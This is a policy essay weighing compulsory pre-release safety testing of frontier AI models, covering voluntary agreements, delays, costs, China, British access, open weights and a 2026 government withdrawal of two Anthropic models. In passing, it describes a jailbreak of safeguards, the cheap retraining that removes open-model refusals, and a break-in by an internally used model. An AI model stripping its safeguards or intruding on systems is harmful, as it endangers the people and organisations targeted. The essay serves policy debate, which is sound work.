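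Agreements are also easier to revise than statutes. CAISI renegotiated its first two in less than two years, while Congress might take much longer to update an outdated compute threshold. But a new administration can weaken an agreement just as quickly. Axios had reported that CAISI was expected to shift from AI safety towards acceleration, and the center's director in the spring of 2026 reportedly held the job for four days. To its credit, CAISI kept testing models anyway, but no law required it to.

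The argument that cooperation encourages candor deserves more weight. A developer that expects help will show testers an odd result and ask them to help interpret it. If the same result could lead to a fine, its lawyers may tell it to hand over only what the law requires. American aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, with protection from penalties for most unintentional violations. The regulator can still ground pilots, so mandatory rules can coexist with candor if the law separates what people volunteer from what inspectors demand.

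Voluntary testing has its best record with companies that want to be tested. SecureBio, CAISI and UK AISI all found faults that developers then fixed, and METR and Redwood could investigate the July incident because OpenAI let them. This record doesn't support relying on consent when a company would rather not be tested, because none of the agreements provides a way to require testing. It also doesn't show that disclosure alone reveals poor testing, since nobody has to repeat the tests that developers describe.

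Some of the cooperation may also depend on the threat of mandatory rules. The Foundation for American Innovation suggested that taking part could help companies avoid "more onerous, formal requirements". CAISI announced its three new agreements a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of AI models, but the negotiations must have begun earlier, so the reports can't fully explain the agreements. In the autumn, the six companies signed their accord while the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They accepted deadlines for it while Congress was weighing bills to block dangerous models. If Congress permanently ruled out compulsory testing, companies would have less reason to keep giving the government their models.

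## Would compulsory testing delay releases, protect large firms or invite political misuse?

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI czar, is one of the best-known opponents of compulsory testing. In August he called an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue to renew their driving licences. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Sacks expects such an agency to delay new models, put the United States at a disadvantage against China and protect Anthropic from competitors. Other critics object that nobody can control a model after publishing its weights, that a president could use a testing agency to punish companies, and that people would mistake a pass for proof of safety.

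### Would models wait in a queue?

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley." Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks," according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026).

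Even a few weeks is a noticeable delay in this industry. The table shows some real and proposed waits, and how much the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow during each one at the rate METR measured in November.

| Wait | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 in summer 2026, at the government's request | 12 days | 8% |
| Testing time that the EU's Code considers appropriate for most risks | 20 business days | 19% |
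| Government access under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 21% |
| Government access in an earlier draft of that order | 90 days | 77% |

If testing delayed every model by a month, customers would always be a month behind, but they would not fall further behind. The delay would grow if an agency received more models than it could test. An agency that can test 24 models a year but receives 30 would have 12 waiting after two years, which is half a year's work. Sacks's prediction would therefore come true if Congress required testing without paying for enough testers, or required a full test of every small update.

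Much of the testing can happen while the developer finishes its own work. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra during the three weeks before its release and reported a fault within four days. Testers need extra time mainly to check the final version or to retest a model after a fix.

Delay can also do harm. Companies use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, so a late model may leave them exposed for longer. Suppose each four-week delay costs customers $300 million in lost benefits, and the disaster testers are looking for would cost $60 billion. The delay is worthwhile if testing prevents more than one such disaster in every 200 releases, or about one every seven years at 30 releases a year. Nobody has the data to say whether testing would prevent that many. But a new flagship model is much more likely than a monthly update to have a dangerous new ability, so a law could reasonably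 require the full four weeks only for flagships.

### Would the cost keep small companies out?

A compliance cost that is the same for every company hurts the small ones most. Perault makes this argument about disclosure rules in *AI Model Facts*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. A large company may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may not have one. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to testing. Anthropic already pays for adversarial tests, so a legal duty would cost it little extra, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face new costs.

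Sacks calls Anthropic's support for regulation "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He noted that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

The bills mostly support his argument. If a year of outside testing cost $10 million, it would take 20 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.2 per cent at one that earns $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act requires continuing assessment only above $5 billion. Companies in the middle tier would need an annual audit. If the audit cost $1 million, the smallest of them would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on it. That company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years,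 so it is unlikely to be a struggling start-up. These costs are assumptions, since neither Perault nor the Fudan scholars give an estimate.

A threshold based only on computation gives small companies less protection. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $139 million

Few start-ups or universities can spend that much on one run, so Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would for now affect mostly rich companies, even though it has no revenue test. The British interpretability certificate would apply from 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. Computing is also getting cheaper, and if its price halves every two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations will cost about $35 million in four years.

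Large companies could also gain an advantage by writing the tests. After a dispute with the government in June, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, methods of getting around a model's safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). These companies know the subject well, but if a law adopted their scale, they would be setting the standard for their future competitors. The agency should therefore have the final say on the scale and consult smaller developers too.

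### Would testing help China?

Sacks argues that China "will not adopt the same constraints". This matters because the competition is close. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

China already reviews AI services before release. Carvao explains that under the Interim Measures of 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its own test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The standard mostly covers forbidden content, including political content, so a model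 could pass and still be very helpful to a hacker.

Chinese developers have nearly caught up while working under these rules, so a review before release does not by itself stop a country from competing. This evidence applies less well to the American proposals, because weeks of expert testing for weapons risks would take more time and money than a content check.

American law could also apply to Chinese companies that sell AI services in the United States, as American safety rules apply to imported cars. American developers would then be at a disadvantage mainly in other countries. If they are six months ahead and each release waits a month, their customers see a five-month lead, but their own researchers can use the new model at once and keep the full six. A rule that restricted internal use would set them back more, because it would slow down work on the next model. Supporters of testing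 have a reason to want such a rule, however, since the Hugging Face break-in came from a model that OpenAI was using internally.

Kahn considers exempting models built for national security, but thinks it would probably be a bad idea. He points out that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

### Could Britain lose access to new models?

Britain has no developer to rival the American leaders, so its government worries about losing access to their models. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that dealing with AI was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, and feared that Britain could legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin,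 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Officials also fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

Companies sometimes hold products back. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months later than in Britain, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU because it found the rules unpredictable. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models in the EU, even though it now requires adversarial testing.

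Britain has about 69 million people to the EU's 450 million, so companies would give up less by leaving the British market. Britain could lower that risk by asking developers for little beyond what they already produce. Developers that have signed the EU's Code must give the AI Office a safety report on each new model, and a British law could require them to send a copy to UK AISI.

Relying on goodwill has not secured Britain's access either. An American export order cut off British users from Anthropic's best models in June, and UK AISI lost access to new models for 17 days in September at the White House's request. No British law caused either interruption. By August, according to Kahn, the British government was studying how much losing access to frontier models would harm the country.

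Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including the lack of a legal power to access models. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, also wants testing before release to become the norm.

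The government is less opposed to such powers than Reynolds's remarks suggest. In October it proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Letting officials test when they see a need is milder than requiring tests of every model, but a company that would leave Britain over mandatory testing might leave over this too.

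### What can a test do once anyone can change the model?

A developer can make a closed model pass a safety test by adding filters and training it to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer publishes the weights, users can leave out the filters and train the refusals away. By the rule of thumb for training compute, retraining a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

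which is one two-millionth of what the model took to train. At the rental price used above, it would cost about $40, though somebody would need many chips at once to hold a model of that size.

Testers of an open-weight model therefore have to assume that its safeguards will fail, and measure what it can do after retraining. The model in the earlier hospital example, which broke into 14 of 40 practice networks, could go on sale behind strong safeguards, but its developer could not safely publish the weights. The Commons committee calls this kind of release "irreversible". The developer cannot recall the copies, and better tools may raise the model's score later, so the limit should also be lower for open models.

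Supporters of open models fear that such tests would amount to a ban. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei also opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants compulsory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit if the strongest open ones failed. But most open models should pass a test of dangerous abilities, and the law's purpose would be to fail those that have such abilities.

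An American testing law could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights on a foreign website. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips and crack down on companies that train models on the outputs of better ones. CAISI can download a foreign model and test it without permission, as it did with DeepSeek. A published warning would give banks and hospitals time to prepare, although the model would remain available.

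American courts might not let the government block the publication of model weights, even within the United States. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of rulings has left little room to regulate open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

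Perault adds that disclosure rules can violate the First Amendment too. A federal appeals court blocked a California rule that required companies to give their opinion on whether their services might expose children to harm. A company could use that ruling to challenge a duty to forecast catastrophic risks. A duty to give testers access would probably be easier to defend in court, because it doesn't make the company express a view.

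It is also unclear who should pay for the harm an altered model does. Suppose an anonymous user removes a model's refusals and a criminal uses the result to shut down a hospital. The criminal has no money, nobody can find the user, and the original developer argues that it published a different product. Under EU guidelines from 2025, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, but removing refusals takes far less.

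A fairer rule would make the original developer liable for dangers that inexpensive retraining exposes, since the developer could have found them by testing. Anyone who adds a new dangerous ability would be liable for it. The rule would discourage some useful open releases, because developers would have to insure against misuse by strangers.

### How did the Commerce Department withdraw two models?

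The best evidence about political misuse comes from June 2026, when the United States had no federal testing law. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Trump administration. Earlier that year, it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department had designated it a "supply-chain risk".

Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a limited group.

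On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

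The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. Another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around its safeguards. Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The technique had revealed a few minor, known weaknesses, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

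The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on new technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. Customers who send a question and receive an answer never obtain the model's weights, and Commerce's 2016 rule did not count potential access to a technology as releasing it. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because the existing ones had not traditionally covered it.

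On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give federal officials its future frontier models for testing before release. According to The Free Press Journal, it also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that assessment did apply to the old safeguards, the withdrawal is hard to justify.

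### Has the United States already created a licensing system?

The order affected other companies too. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). The administration reportedly cleared a broad release on 8 July.

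*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government now decides when companies may release frontier models, without explicit congressional authority. The June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but companies saw what happened to Anthropic ten days later. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models and refused to publish it.

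Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, followed it with *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) on the legal site Lawfare. He points out that the public still does not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. A company cannot prove that it has met conditions it has never seen. The secrecy would also make favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic National Committee.

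"De facto licensing" may be slightly too strong, because only one company is known to have received an order, and the legal theory behind it might not survive a serious court challenge. But a developer preparing a release has to consider what the government did, and losing a few weeks on the market can do a lot of damage before any court rules.

### Would a testing law make political misuse easier?

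The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point created with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power". This objection is stronger than the June case alone suggests, because in that case Commerce had to issue an order to remove Fable 5. If every new model needed an agency's approval, an official could hurt a company just by not acting on its application.

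But the government removed Fable 5 without a testing law, so rejecting one would not remove this power. The existing power comes with few of the protections a new law could provide. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the June decision because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and acted only after the model was in use. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process.

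Fixed criteria would have made a difference in June. If the law had required equal treatment of equally capable models, Commerce would have had to explain why it acted against Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5. If the law had also required written evidence, Anthropic's engineers could have tried to reproduce the supposed cyber weapon, and independent experts could have judged whether it was one.

Court review helps only if it is fast. A lawsuit against the order came on 23 June, 11 days after the withdrawal, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Even the FRONTIER Act might not have helped Anthropic, because a provisional order under it could keep most challenges out of court for 45 days, and the June withdrawal ended well before then. A better law would let the government act at once in an emergency, but end the order after perhaps seven days unless a judge extended it.

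Congress would also have to prevent an administration that could not meet the new law's standard of proof from sending another export letter instead. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and judicial review to apply whatever legal authority the government uses. A testing law with such a provision would probably reduce the risk of political misuse, but without it the law would give a hostile administration a second way to target developers.

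### Would a pass create false confidence?

Fable 5 also shows that good test results may not keep a model on the market. Before its release, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after the launch, the US government forced the model off the market. Anthropic cited the tests in its defense, as any developer would if it had passed a compulsory test.

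False confidence could make testing harmful. Suppose a test halves the chance of a serious accident each time someone uses a model for risky work, but official approval triples companies' use of the model for that work. The expected number of accidents then rises by 50 per cent (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

Developers already advertise the results of voluntary tests, and a law could control how they describe those results. It could forbid developers to call a model "government-approved" or "certified safe". A public notice would list the model version, the dangers tested for and the time the testers had. The notice could expire after six months, because new tools and methods of attack may make the result out of date.

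The bigger danger is that passing a test could protect a developer from lawsuits. American medical law shows that this depends on how Congress writes the statute. In 2008 the Supreme Court rejected a patient's claim over a heart catheter that had burst during surgery, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device and the medical devices law overrode conflicting state requirements. The drug law had no comparable provision, so a year later the court upheld damages for a musician who had lost her arm after an injection of an approved drug.

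If an AI law did not specify whether passing a federal test bars state claims, developers could argue that it does. The FRONTIER Act would leave general state laws in force, which should protect most negligence claims, but an explicit rule would be safer. Under such a rule, a jury could consider a pass as evidence of reasonable care, but a pass would not be a defense in itself. Developers would still have a reason to cooperate if a pass also protected them from punitive damages, provided they had told the testers about every relevant fault they knew of.
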